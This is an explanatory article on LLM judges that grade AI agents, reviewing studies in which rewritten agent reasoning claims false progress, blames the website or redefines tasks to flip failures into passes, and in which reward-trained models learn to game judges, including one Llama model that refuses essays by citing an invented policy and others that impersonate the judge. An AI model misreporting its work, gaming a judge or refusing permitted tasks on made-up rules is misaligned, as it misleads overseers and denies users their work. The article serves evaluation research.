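# LLM judges that see claims and evidence but not the agent's reasoning

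## What an LLM judge is and what it can be shown

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the record of some work and returns a verdict or a score. The work usually comes from another language model, and may be a single reply or everything an AI agent did over dozens of steps in a browser or a company's files. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks have no answer key. The verdict depends a good deal on which parts of the record the judge reads. The agent's own description of what it did, for example, can mislead the judge.

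*Gaming the Judge* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, describes an LLM judge evaluating a web agent. The agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, for 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. At its third step, it clicked 31 March as the check-in date. It ticked the filters for both meals, opened a hotel page and stopped with a room at ¥15,325 a night. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the screenshots. It returned "failure" and cited the incorrect check-in date as the cause.

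The researchers then had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite only the agent's reasoning. In the rewritten version, the agent reports at step three that it has selected 30 March and that the system has confirmed the date. The click on 31 March stayed in the record next to the false report. This time the judge returned "success" and credited the agent with applying the required filters.

The agent didn't write the false sentences, so the case is evidence of a weakness in the judge but doesn't show how often agents write such things unprompted. Invented progress of this kind raised some judges' pass rates for failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points, so the weakness isn't limited to one run.

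### Where judges are used, and why a test is not always enough

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being judged, ŷ is the verdict and C is the context the developer supplies: the task, and perhaps a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). Such a judge works from x, C and whatever it learned in training, and cannot retrieve anything else. Its verdict can be a score for one item, a comparison between two or a ranking of several (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*). Verdicts on agents are commonly a plain success or failure, either for the whole task or for each criterion in a rubric.

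Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to decide which machine-written examples go into a training set, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A lenient judge inflates benchmark scores. When its verdicts serve as rewards, training also strengthens behaviour that the judge wrongly accepted, and the model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

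If someone can write down the right result beforehand, a program can check the agent's output against it without a judge. But good results are often hard to specify in advance. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents and compared the experts' labels with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. The checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. For instance, a rule that accepts only one listing on a classifieds site will reject an agent that found another valid one.

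The LLM judges in the same study made the opposite error, passing runs that had failed. They recognised between 71% and 90% of the successes, but fewer than 70% of the runs they passed had succeeded, compared with 83.8% of those the rules passed. The judges used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

Much agent work mixes both kinds of requirement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks semi-verifiable. One of its examples is an agent that tracks a user's spending and updates a savings report. A program can compare the stored savings goal with the $20,000 that the user wanted. It cannot easily tell whether the report attributes February's overspending to one-off purchases, so a language model checks that.

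### The record of a run

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Lù and colleagues write it as a series:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ

Each o is an observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a page. Each r is the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting, and each a is the action it took. The browser, B, turns an action into the next observation: oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ). The reasoning may influence which action the agent picks, but it is not an input to B, so the same action on the same page has the same result whatever the agent wrote. The researchers could therefore rewrite every line of reasoning in the Beppu run without changing the facts of the run.

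The agent's account is somewhat broader than r. It includes everything the agent writes about its own work, such as the reasoning, any progress notes and the closing report. The closing report is an awkward case because in many tasks it is also the product. The Beppu user asked for a package, so the agent had to deliver the name of the room. A judge has to read that answer to check it, but does not have to accept it as proof that the dates were right.

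An atomic claim is a single statement that a judge can check on its own and find supported, contradicted or undecided. "The agent set the check-in date to 30 March 2025" is atomic, whereas "The agent found a suitable package" combines claims about the dates, the two meals and the price. Evidence is material that bears on a claim and does not depend on the agent's own account. The recorded click at step three is evidence about the check-in date, and it contradicts the claim. The agent's statement that the system had confirmed the date is not evidence, however specific it sounds.

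Evidence can come from outside the trajectory. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on checking agents that operate computers, describes a task that called for one video, where the agent recorded three clips and claimed completion. Two other judges certified the run, but the verifier under test read the app's media store on the live machine and refuted the claim. In another case, both of the other judges failed the agent, but the verifier correctly passed the run because the app's playback database held the queue in the order the user had asked for.

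Sanayei and colleagues attach a locator to each claim so that its evidence can be retrieved. The locator points to the exact location of the evidence, such as a named field in a budget file or an event in the trajectory. If a program follows the locator and finds nothing there, the claim gets no support.

### Four views of the same run

A developer can show a judge the whole of this record or only some of it. Four choices matter most here.

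| View | What the judge reads | What it can check | What it finds in the Beppu run, with the rewritten account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer alone | The request and the closing reply | Whether the reply fits the request and is consistent with itself | A recommended package, and no record of the dates searched |
| Full trajectory | Observations, reasoning, actions and reply | Every step, and whether the agent's words match its actions | A click on 31 March beside a statement that it was 30 March |
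| Trajectory without reasoning | Observations and actions | What happened and in what order | A click on 31 March, with no explanation |
| Claims with evidence | One claim and the material its locator points to | Whether that material supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided | "Check-in was 30 March" beside the recorded click |

A judge that is shown only the final answer can miss a fault. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk and planted known faults in correct runs. In one fault, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check. The customer gets the same reply either way, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply receives identical input for the good run and the bad one. Mohammadi compared 151 pairs in which the planted fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge gave both runs in every pair the same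 verdict.

The same model did far better when it was shown every step and told to check each one. It flagged all the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs. But it still missed faults in the runs where Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to the reply. It flagged one of the promises every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. So what a judge is shown limits which faults it can find, and it may still miss many of those.

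Working systems often mix the views. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges of web agents. The WebVoyager judge reads screenshots and the final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and selected screenshots but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, reads the actions, screenshots and final answer, and gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. They report that WebVoyager passed at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, while their own verifier passed between 1% and 8%. The difference can't be credited to the view alone, because the three systems in their standard forms run on different models, and only the Universal Verifier writes a rubric for each task.

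The claims-with-evidence view is the narrowest. In the system that Sanayei and colleagues built, each claim that needs interpretation goes to an isolated check, a separate model call that reads only that claim and its cited evidence. The agent's confident narration is not included unless somebody cites it as evidence. But the checks depend on whoever writes the claims. If nobody writes one about the check-in date, no isolated check will catch the wrong click.

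### Missing sources and missing testimony

Papers on LLM judges use "blind" for two different kinds of missing input. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, use it for a judge that lacks the source material an answer had to respect. Sanayei and colleagues call a judge "trace-blind" when it cannot read the record of the run. Neither term refers to a judge that has all the facts and lacks only the agent's account.

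In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not answer from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but the same judge flagged the reply when it was also shown the passages.

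A more capable judge would not have solved this. Suppose the passages don't mention cost in one case and give a range in another. The assistant's reply, word for word the same, would be correct in the first case and wrong in the second. A judge that sees only the reply has no basis for telling the cases apart, except any background information it has about building costs. Across the three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed more than tenfold.

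A judge that can't see the agent's reasoning is in a better position than one that can't see the sources, because the second judge lacks facts that no explanation from the agent can safely replace. If every line of reasoning were deleted from the Beppu run, the record would still show the click on 31 March. A run with the right date and a run with the wrong one still differ in their actions and observations, so the judge can in principle tell them apart. It does lose the agent's explanation of why it clicked where it did and what it took each page to show. That explanation has some value. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* recognised fewer real successes without it, probably because a bare list of clicks is hard to interpret.

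Sometimes an agent's report is the only record of an event, such as an error message that no screenshot or log captured. A judge that requires evidence must then leave the claim undecided. Experiments can also fail to separate evidence from the agent's testimony. A trajectory contains both tool outputs and reasoning, so if a researcher withholds all of it, the result cannot show which of the two the judge needed.

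### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can go wrong by passing a failed run or by failing a successful one. Two rates keep these errors apart. Take a made-up batch of 200 runs:

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Run failed | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. Most papers call it the false positive rate. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, here 102 out of 120, or 85%.

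A judge's false acceptance rate and recall are only informative together. A judge that passes every run has perfect recall, even though it also accepts every faulty run. Mohammadi's smallest judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean runs, so its false acceptance rate was 1% but its recall was zero. Mohammadi, like some others, defines recall as the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and by that definition the same judge has a recall of 99%.

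Precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, is less stable. In the table it is 102 out of 122, or 84%. If the same judge, with the same error rates, graded 1,000 attempts at a harder task and only 100 had succeeded, it would pass 85 successes and 225 failures, and precision would drop to 27%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging recall and the share of failures that the judge rejects. This average does not change with the share of successes, and for the made-up judge it is 80% (the average of 85% and 75%).

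Real judges with similar overall scores can differ a lot in which errors they make. On the unaltered accounts in *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o had a recall of 91.6% and a false acceptance rate of 29.2%, while o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, had 80.2% and 6.4%. Their F1 scores, a common average of precision and recall, were close, at 0.85 and 0.87. But if the judges had been used to assign training rewards, GPT-4o would have rewarded more than four times as many failed runs as o4-mini. GPT-5, rather than a human, supplied the labels behind these figures for 500 of the 800 runs, after a check against one annotator on 50 tasks.

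## How an agent's account changes a judge's verdict

The Beppu run shows that a false report can reverse a correct verdict, but a single run can't show how often that happens. *Gaming the Judge* first ran two browser agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, on 50 web tasks. The researchers told one to report its problems plainly and the other to write confidently and treat any problem as minor. The two agents completed almost the same share of the tasks, but the judges gave the confident one credit for work it had not finished. Its judged success rate exceeded its true rate by 19.6 percentage points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and by 22.9 points with GPT-4o.

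This is weak evidence, because an instruction about how to write can also change what an agent does, and GPT-4o passes many failed runs even when nobody has coached the agent. The researchers needed pairs of runs that differed only in the agent's words.

### An experiment that changes only the words

The study used 800 recorded runs covering 659 web tasks, from shopping and booking to filling in forms. Three hundred came from AgentRewardBench, the collection that Lù and colleagues had labelled, and the other 500 were new runs by agents built on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 405B. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the reasoning at every step, using only that step and the ones before it.

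Each step i of the original run T is (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is the observation, rᵢ is the agent's reasoning and aᵢ is the action. In the altered run T′, each step is (oᵢ, r′ᵢ, aᵢ). The observations and actions are identical, so both runs should get the same verdict. If a judge marks T as a failure and T′ as a success, the new reasoning text caused the change.

The rewriting took five forms. Two changed the style, making the agent sound either confident and competent or slow and careful. For both, the researchers told Claude not to add any claim that wasn't in the record. The other three changed the content. One invented progress, another blamed the website for problems that never occurred, and the last redefined the task so that whatever the agent had done seemed to satisfy it.

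Nine models served as judges, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Pixtral-12B. Each read the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the screenshots, then gave a verdict of success or failure.

### Measuring the damage

The researchers used three measures. Write J for the judge and FAR for its false acceptance rate. Then:

Flip rate = Pr[J(T′) = success | J(T) = failure], counted over runs that really failed

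Absolute change = FAR(T′) − FAR(T)

Relative change = [FAR(T′) − FAR(T)] / FAR(T)

GPT-4o's results under invented progress show how the three measures are related. Out of every 1,000 failed runs, it passed about 292 with the original reasoning and rejected 708. Under invented progress, about 296 of those rejections became passes, a flip rate of 41.8%. A few runs changed from pass to reject, so total passes rose by slightly less than 296, to roughly 565. The false acceptance rate therefore rose by 27.3 points, a relative increase of 93.8%. The paper's abstract reports inflation of "up to 90%", which fits the relative measure and not the absolute one.

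Each measure can mislead on its own. The relative change looks large for a judge that started with few errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that the flip rate has a similar fault. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and flips on 40 has a flip rate of 50%. So does a judge that rejects only four and flips on two, although it accepted nearly everything to begin with. They prefer to report the rejection rates for wrong and right answers separately.

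### Invented progress

Invented progress did the most harm on average. It raised the false acceptance rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points. GLM-4.1V and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B passed more than half of the failed runs. Pixtral-12B's rate, already 42%, rose by about 36 points. The rates for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 rose much less, by about 7.5 points each.

Blaming the website also worked on these more resistant judges. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points, a relative increase of 50%, and o4-mini's by 7.5 points, which more than doubled it.

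The researchers tested whether the judges were bad at reading screenshots and so relied on the text. They had GPT-5-mini caption every screenshot and gave GPT-4o the captions in place of the images.

| What GPT-4o read | Rise in false acceptance | Relative rise | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 27.3 points | 93.8% | 41.8% |
| Captions | 17.5 points | 75.8% | 32.7% |

Replacing the images with captions reduced the effect by about a third, so poor reading of images may be part of the problem. But GPT-4o still reversed nearly a third of its correct rejections when both the account and the evidence were text. This comparison used only one judge, and captions can leave out important details.

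They also read verdicts that had flipped and found four recurring errors. In the case of the wrong check-in date in Beppu, for example, the judge accepted the agent's explanation over the recorded actions.

In other cases the judge relaxed the task's requirements. One user wanted cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025, with their durations. The agent found none and stopped. After Claude rewrote the agent's account to present the failed search as a thorough check, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the run and treated the absence of cruises as a valid result. Another user asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. The agent found a $1.08 billion sale, recognised that the property was an office complex, and finished by asking whether it should keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4 passed this run after a rewrite that only made the account sound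 more confident.

Judges also mistook effort for completion, as when an agent had looked at only some of the relevant results but its rewritten reasoning emphasized how systematic it was. They accepted excuses too. One agent that should have found a hotel submitted a contact form instead, and the judge accepted this because the reasoning included complaints about login problems.

Comparing each statement with the record would catch the first of these errors, but would not reliably catch the others. "The agent searched the site and found no cruises" and "the agent submitted a contact form" are both true, but the judge was wrong about what the user had asked for. To catch such errors, a system would have to check claims that come from the user's request, such as "the answer lists the duration of each cruise", as well as the claims the agent chose to make.

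### Confident tone and other rhetoric

The two changes of style did less. Confident language raised false acceptance by 5 to 10 points. Careful-sounding deliberation had a smaller effect still.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether rhetoric affects how LLM judges grade mathematics, where tone should not affect the score. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which human annotators then checked. They left these solutions unchanged but added one of seven appeals: to the judge's own past verdicts, to majority opinion, to an expert's approval, to the judge's role as a logical evaluator, to the effort behind the work, to hardship, or to the judge's vanity. Fourteen models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, scored the results from 0 to 5.

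Hwang and colleagues found modest effects, with a largest rise of 8% for a single appeal. GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its average score for flawed solutions to competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 when the text appealed to the judge's own past verdicts. Across the four judges with detailed results, this kind of appeal raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, compared with seven for the appeal to hardship.

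Hwang and colleagues also give an average rise for each appeal, from 3.55% for past verdicts down to 0.89% for hardship, but they average only the cases in which the score went up. GPT-4o's scores rose in 14 of 42 combinations and fell by about 0.7% on average across all 42. The appeal to majority opinion backfired with GPT-4o, lowering its scores on every benchmark.

Appeals had a stronger effect when combined. When a solution appealed to both the judge's past verdicts and its role, the scores given by Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized judge, rose by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems. When one solution in each pair included the appeal to past verdicts, its win rate rose from 36% to 42%. Most of the gain came from pairs the judge had previously called a tie.

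These results can't be compared directly with those for web agents, because they are percentage changes in a score out of 5 rather than changes in a pass rate. But they show the effect of rhetoric that makes no new claim about the work itself, such as an invented expert endorsement, which is false but doesn't change any of the algebra.

### Honest reasoning behind wrong answers

In all of these experiments, someone had set out to mislead the judge. Most agents that fail are probably just mistaken, and their reasoning explains why the wrong answer looked right to them. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) studied this case in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had models answer factual and mathematical questions and left the models' reasoning unedited. Judges then marked each answer twice without a reference answer, once seeing only the question and the answer,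 and once seeing the reasoning as well.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked who the girl was in Green Day's "21 Guns". It began its reasoning by placing the song on the wrong album, and the rest of its reasoning looked coherent but led to the wrong name.

The table gives results for 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual queries. Tu and colleagues report accepted errors as a share of all answers, so their figures have been converted here to false acceptance rates.

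| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | The same answers with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | The same answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

For Qwen3-8B's answers, the effect of seeing the reasoning depended on the judge's ability. The weak judge accepted far more errors, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found mistakes they had missed without the reasoning. But Claude's recall fell from 91% to 56%.

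The strong judges lost their advantage when they evaluated DeepSeek-V3.1's answers. Seeing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87%, and Claude's from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is so plausible and well organised, even when its answer is wrong, that it misleads every judge, but they did not test this directly. If they're right, a judge that evaluates today's agent well may do badly with a more capable one, even if the new agent isn't trying to deceive anybody.

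Judges also differed widely in mathematics. Tu and colleagues assembled 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to problems from MATH500, a set of competition-level questions. Qwen3-14B accepted 34% of the wrong answers when it did not see the reasoning and 87% when it did. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 1% to 9%. The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

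### A lower bar for right and wrong answers alike

On factual questions, a judge has little except its own memory to check an answer against. Cai and colleagues also gave their judges the evidence. They built a benchmark from questions about medical images, charts and photographs, and all 14 judges always saw the image. GPT-5.4 mini supplied 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, and several kinds of explanation for each: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had led to the answer, and persuasive versions using 41 different techniques.

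Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification raised this to 70.3%, step-by-step reasoning to 71.4%, and persuasive arguments to 70.1%. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added.

The judges also accepted more of the right answers, 87% to 88% instead of 77%. So the explanations might have made them worse at telling right from wrong, or merely readier to say yes. Cai and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

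d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily, whether they are right or wrong.

Without explanations, the average rates are 0.424 for W and 0.233 for R, which give a d′ of about 0.54 and a c of about −0.46. With plain justifications, W falls to 0.297 and R to 0.126, so d′ is about 0.61 and c about −0.84. The judges separated right from wrong about as well as before, but they were more lenient. When Cai and colleagues calculated the values judge by judge, c fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45 across the three kinds of explanation, and the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

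A developer who tracks only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the judges accepted more wrong answers. Average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the extra wrong ones. The accuracy of one judge, Gemma 3-27B, rose even though it accepted 8 to 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers.

### Which judges resist

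In *Gaming the Judge*, a judge's performance on ordinary runs was a poor guide to how easily invented progress would mislead it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly identical F1 scores on the original reasoning (0.850 and 0.855), but invented progress raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 27 points and Claude's by about 7.5.

Part of the reason is that judges with similar F1 scores can have very different false acceptance rates, as GPT-4o and o4-mini did. The other part is probably that the agent's account mostly agrees with the record in ordinary test data, so a judge that checks the screenshots and a judge that takes the agent's word return much the same verdicts. Their verdicts differ only when the account and the record conflict.

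The false acceptance rate on unaltered runs was a better warning sign. It started at 16% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% for o4-mini, and rose only a little on altered runs. It started at 29% for GPT-4o and 42% for Pixtral-12B, and rose a lot for both. Four judges are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could at least treat a high starting rate as a bad sign.

Using a larger model did not protect against rhetoric either. Hwang and colleagues found that rhetoric swayed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more often than the 8-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini.

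A persuasive explanation can also sway a judge on questions it answers correctly by itself. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy image questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of the questions correctly by themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when these came without explanations, but 77% when they came with persuasive ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6 percentage points when the wrong answers came with an argument.

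Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations. Gemini's verdicts barely depended on what the explanation contained, whereas Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On another set of images, however, Luna accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the same models might do better at higher ones. In a separate test where judges reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

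### Would it be enough to remove the rhetoric?

Filtering confidence, flattery and appeals to authority out of an agent's account, to leave a neutral report, would probably not remove most of its harmful effect on a judge's verdict. Most of the evidence suggests that tone is not the main cause.

In *Gaming the Judge*, accounts of invented progress distorted the most susceptible judges' verdicts several times as much as a confident style did. But the researchers also asked for these accounts to sound confident, so the comparison shows what false content adds to a confident tone. It doesn't show how well the same falsehoods would work in a neutral tone.

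Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications did as much damage as persuasive ones. They had three language models rate how rhetorical each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, the rank correlation between these ratings and the harm done was 0.00. Threats, rated the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and dense factual argument, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. By these averages, a filter that turned every persuasive explanation into a plain one would not have reduced the harm. The techniques' average ratings ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0, so the result may not hold for extreme rhetoric.

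The results for the control texts are consistent with this. Judges were slightly less willing to accept an answer when it came with general talk of careful analysis that said nothing about the question. They were much less willing when it came with reasoning borrowed from a different question, whether the answer was right or wrong. An explanation made judges more likely to accept an answer only if it gave specific reasons for that answer.

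Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant general-knowledge statements at the start of the reasoning behind Qwen3-8B's answers. GPT-4o's pass rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were correct. Making all four statements false changed much less. GPT-4o's pass rate rose slightly, to 23.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell to zero. The same statements affected GPT-4o less when they came at the end of the reasoning. So form does matter to these judges, at least in whether the text is coherent. But removing rhetoric from a coherent argument would leave it coherent, and a filter that broke up the argument would lead judges to reject good work.

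A filter could remove the harmful part only by checking the statements against the record to find the false ones, which is the judge's job. It could instead withhold the explanation and keep the answer, but agents often give both in one closing report. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into a single response, ratings of wrong answers rose by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate.

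Accurate material can also mislead judges if it is chosen to suit the answer. On a further set of images, Cai and colleagues' judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. The researchers then drew a red box around the object the answer named, and the rejection rate fell to 50.3%, even though the box was in the right place and added no false statement.

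## Training a model against a judge it can persuade

Most studies of persuasion use fixed sets of answers. When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, the model's answers change in response to the judge, and the model can become more persuasive even though nobody told it to mislead anyone.

### How the loop works

Several of the experiments described below use a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In each round, the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of its group:

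Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive A and less likely to write those with a negative one. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

Suppose a question is too hard for the model, so all eight answers are wrong. An accurate judge gives every answer zero, so none stands out and the model learns nothing from the question. Now suppose the judge wrongly passes one of them. The scores are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The accepted answer gets an A of about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so the model learns only the judge's mistake from this question.

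GRPO applies the same advantage, A, to every word of an answer. If an answer scores well because the judge accepts an invented source in the second paragraph, training also makes the greeting in the first paragraph more likely. Over many rounds, though, training most reinforces the features that consistently earn high scores.

A model can only learn to exploit an error that it sometimes triggers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how often this happens by multiplying how often the model writes a certain kind of text by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If 4% of responses contain the text and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the model receives about one undeserved reward per training step in that study's setup, or 300 over a run of 300 steps. At roughly this scale, models exploited a judge that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. For another judge, the estimate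 stayed below 0.17 undeserved rewards per step, and the researchers decided not to train against that judge.

### A worked example

Take a made-up set of questions that the model can't answer correctly. At first, 95% of its answers are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but come with a persuasive account. The judge passes 20% of the plain ones and 60% of the persuasive ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each update trains the model to reproduce the mix of answers that the judge passed:

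new share = old share × pass rate for that kind of answer / average pass rate

Of the model's first 1,000 answers, 50 are persuasive and 950 are plain. The judge passes 30 of the persuasive answers and 190 of the plain ones, so persuasive answers make up about 14% of those that pass. After the first update, they also make up about 14% of what the model writes, up from 5%.

| Updates so far | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers the judge passes | Right answers |
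|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| 1 | 14% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 59% | 43% | 0% |
| 4 | 81% | 52% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 57% | 0% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it more than double, even though every answer is still wrong. The judge hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 22% to 57% because the model now mostly writes the kind of wrong answer that this judge accepts most often. A false acceptance rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the time training ends.

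The outcome is better if the model can find right answers. Suppose 10% of its first answers are right, 85% are plainly wrong and 5% are persuasive but wrong, and the judge passes 80% of the right ones. After three updates, 74% of the answers are right, and the share that are persuasive but wrong has tripled to 16%. Most of the errors are now persuasive, and the judge's false acceptance rate has doubled to 45%. The share of persuasive wrong answers then starts to fall, because right answers pass more often. The harm is therefore likely to be greatest on tasks where the model rarely succeeds.

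### When the reference judge is fooled as well

One way to notice this problem is to have the same answers graded by a stronger judge that plays no part in the training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as this reference judge. It scored responses to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples. The researchers then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the scores. Some gave a score directly, while others were trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning so that they would reason before scoring.

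The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. During training, the reference judge graded the models' responses to 1,000 test requests.

Most of the models trained against a judge that scored directly eventually earned its top score of 9, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did adding a rubric that the reference judge had written for each request.

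The 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem. Scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read the output of one of the resulting models, which was based on Llama, they found that it was refusing to do its tasks.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model replied that platform policy forbade it to write text, and added a line suggesting that its response had ended. After that line, it praised the refusal as correct and quoted an invented policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The model used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. The reference judge still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

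The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. This version added requirements that the user had never set and that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The Llama model learned to do this from rewards alone, whereas Claude redefined tasks in a similar way in *Gaming the Judge* because the researchers told it to.

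The small judges' agreement with the reference judge poorly predicted how they would perform in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Training against the first led to models whose scores from the reference judge collapsed. Training against the second avoided that collapse but produced a model that refused to write essays.

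The models in this study wrote no separate reasoning before answering, so hiding reasoning from the judges would have changed nothing. Everything that fooled the judges was in the response itself. Checking individual claims might have helped, because "The response contains at least 350 words on habits" is false for a refusal, and nobody could find a source for the invented policy.

### Similar behaviour in other training runs

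*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a baseline run with one model and no opponent, in which rewards rose as accuracy fell. The model began to insert comments impersonating the judge, write in authoritative language and declare some problems flawed. The paper proposes debate between models as a remedy.

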